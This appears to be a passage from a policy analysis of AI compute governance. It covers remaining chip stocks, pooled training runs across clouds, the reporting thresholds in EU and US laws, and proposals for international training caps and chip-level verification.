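| 1 | 88% | almost all |
| 2 | 63% | almost all |
| 3 | none | 88% |
| 4 | none | 63% |
| 5 | none | none |

If chips have a five-year life, 26 million H100e would remain after four years. They could still perform about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days, 140 times the compute used to train Grok 4. So a production limit alone would take years to prevent runs larger than Grok 4's.

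Owners who couldn't buy newer chips would keep their old ones running much longer. This weakens one reply available to supporters of production limits, that chips age. Breakdowns would still gradually reduce the stock, particularly if manufacturers also stopped making replacement parts.

A better reply is that large training runs would compete with users for chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing while demand for tokens kept rising, chip rents would climb steeply and each large run would cost its developer more in lost sales. This would restrain companies much more than a government that had decided to train a model at any price.

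A country under export limits could still complete a large training run by pooling its chips. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had just over 1 million H100e, plus perhaps 0.3 to 1.6 million in smuggled chips. If the Chinese government had pooled all of these and achieved 25% utilisation, it could have completed a run of 3e27 to 6e27 FLOP in 100 days, six to eleven times the size of Grok 4's run, although the mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips would have made this difficult. Export limits have a larger effect on a country's share of the world's chips. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year and one country's stays the same, that country's share falls by 85% in two years. Its companies may still be able to rent chips abroad, so export limits do not fully control access unless cloud companies also check their customers.

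### Who can see a pooled run

To control existing chips, a government has to know how people use them. The developer knows the size of a run exactly. A cloud company knows which customer has which chips, how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange, but it does not normally see the model or the training data. The satellite images and permits that Epoch AI uses to track large sites do not show whether the chips there are training models or running them for users.

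When a training run is pooled across several companies' clouds, each company sees only its own part. A run of 1e26 FLOP spread evenly over five clouds would need only about 7,700 H100e at each for 100 days. In synchronous training, very heavy traffic between sites would suggest that they were working together. Low-communication training can need so little traffic that it would not stand out. Chips that generate rollouts for reinforcement learning are even harder to tell apart from chips serving users.

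A regulator could recognize a training run split across several clouds if every cloud reported its large customers and used the same identifier for each one. A developer acting openly would have little reason to obstruct this, but one that wanted to hide a run could rent through several companies, so the clouds would have to check who ultimately controls each customer.

### Training thresholds and cloud reporting

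European and American rules for large runs rely mainly on the developer to report.

| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | developer | 1e25 FLOP | in force, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | developer | 1e26 FLOP | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | developer | 1e26 FLOP | signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |
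| President Biden's 2023 executive order | developer and cluster owner | 1e26 FLOP, or a cluster of 1e20 FLOP/s | revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed US cloud rule of January 2024 | cloud company | foreign customers training large models that could aid cyberattacks | not adopted before the 2023 order was revoked |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 1e25 FLOP. The Commission can therefore learn of a run while it is still being planned. The California law requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but not to announce a run before it starts. Neither law depends on where the chips are, so a pooled run counts the same as one at a single site. Besides pretraining, the EU act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of training data, and the California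 law includes later reinforcement learning.

A training run can reach the thresholds with a small share of the installed stock. At 30% utilisation, about 3,900 H100e can perform 1e25 FLOP in 100 days, and 39,000 can perform 1e26. But the higher threshold does not cover some of the most capable models, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

Biden's order came closest to monitoring the chips themselves. Rozenshtein notes that it relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information. Owners had to report any cluster capable of 1e20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The definition covered only machines in one data centre with fast links between them, so a developer could have stayed below the threshold by joining several smaller sites. A president could issue a similar order while the act is in force,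 but the power to demand information expires along with most of the act.

The proposed cloud rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021, so revoking Biden's order did not remove their legal basis. The rule would not have covered American customers, who rent most of the largest clusters. The EU act does not require comparable reporting from cloud companies.

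### International caps and registered sites

Some proposals would set a worldwide limit on training. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposed a cap of 1e27 FLOP for training a model and a separate limit of 1e20 FLOP/s for running one. OpenAI's fleet of about 4.5 million H100e could reach the training cap in nine days at 30% utilisation, and all the world's AI chips together could reach it in little more than a day. Owners would have far more chips than they could legally use in one run, and the cap would depend on close supervision of those chips. A fixed cap also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the same amount of computing achieves three times as much each year, a run at the cap two years from now would achieve as much as a run nine times larger today.

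The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training above 1e24 FLOP and require countries to place every cluster of more than 16 H100e in a registered, monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need over six years to perform 1e24 FLOP at 30% utilisation, so a single hidden cluster below the limit would pose little risk. The proposal covers installed chips directly, but depends on governments finding them. That should be feasible for the large sites, which hold much of the computing power, but much harder for the millions of older or smuggled chips in small data centres. Low-communication training could let someone combine many small clusters.

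In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check compliance. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine snapshots from a random sample of chips, and developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm which training run had produced each snapshot. A large run uses so many chips that even a small sample would probably include some of them, wherever they were. Owners of installed chips would have to accept new built-in software. Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory so that nobody could gather a large number in secret. For the tens of millions of H100e already sold, governments would have to reconstruct the tracking records from sales and customs data.
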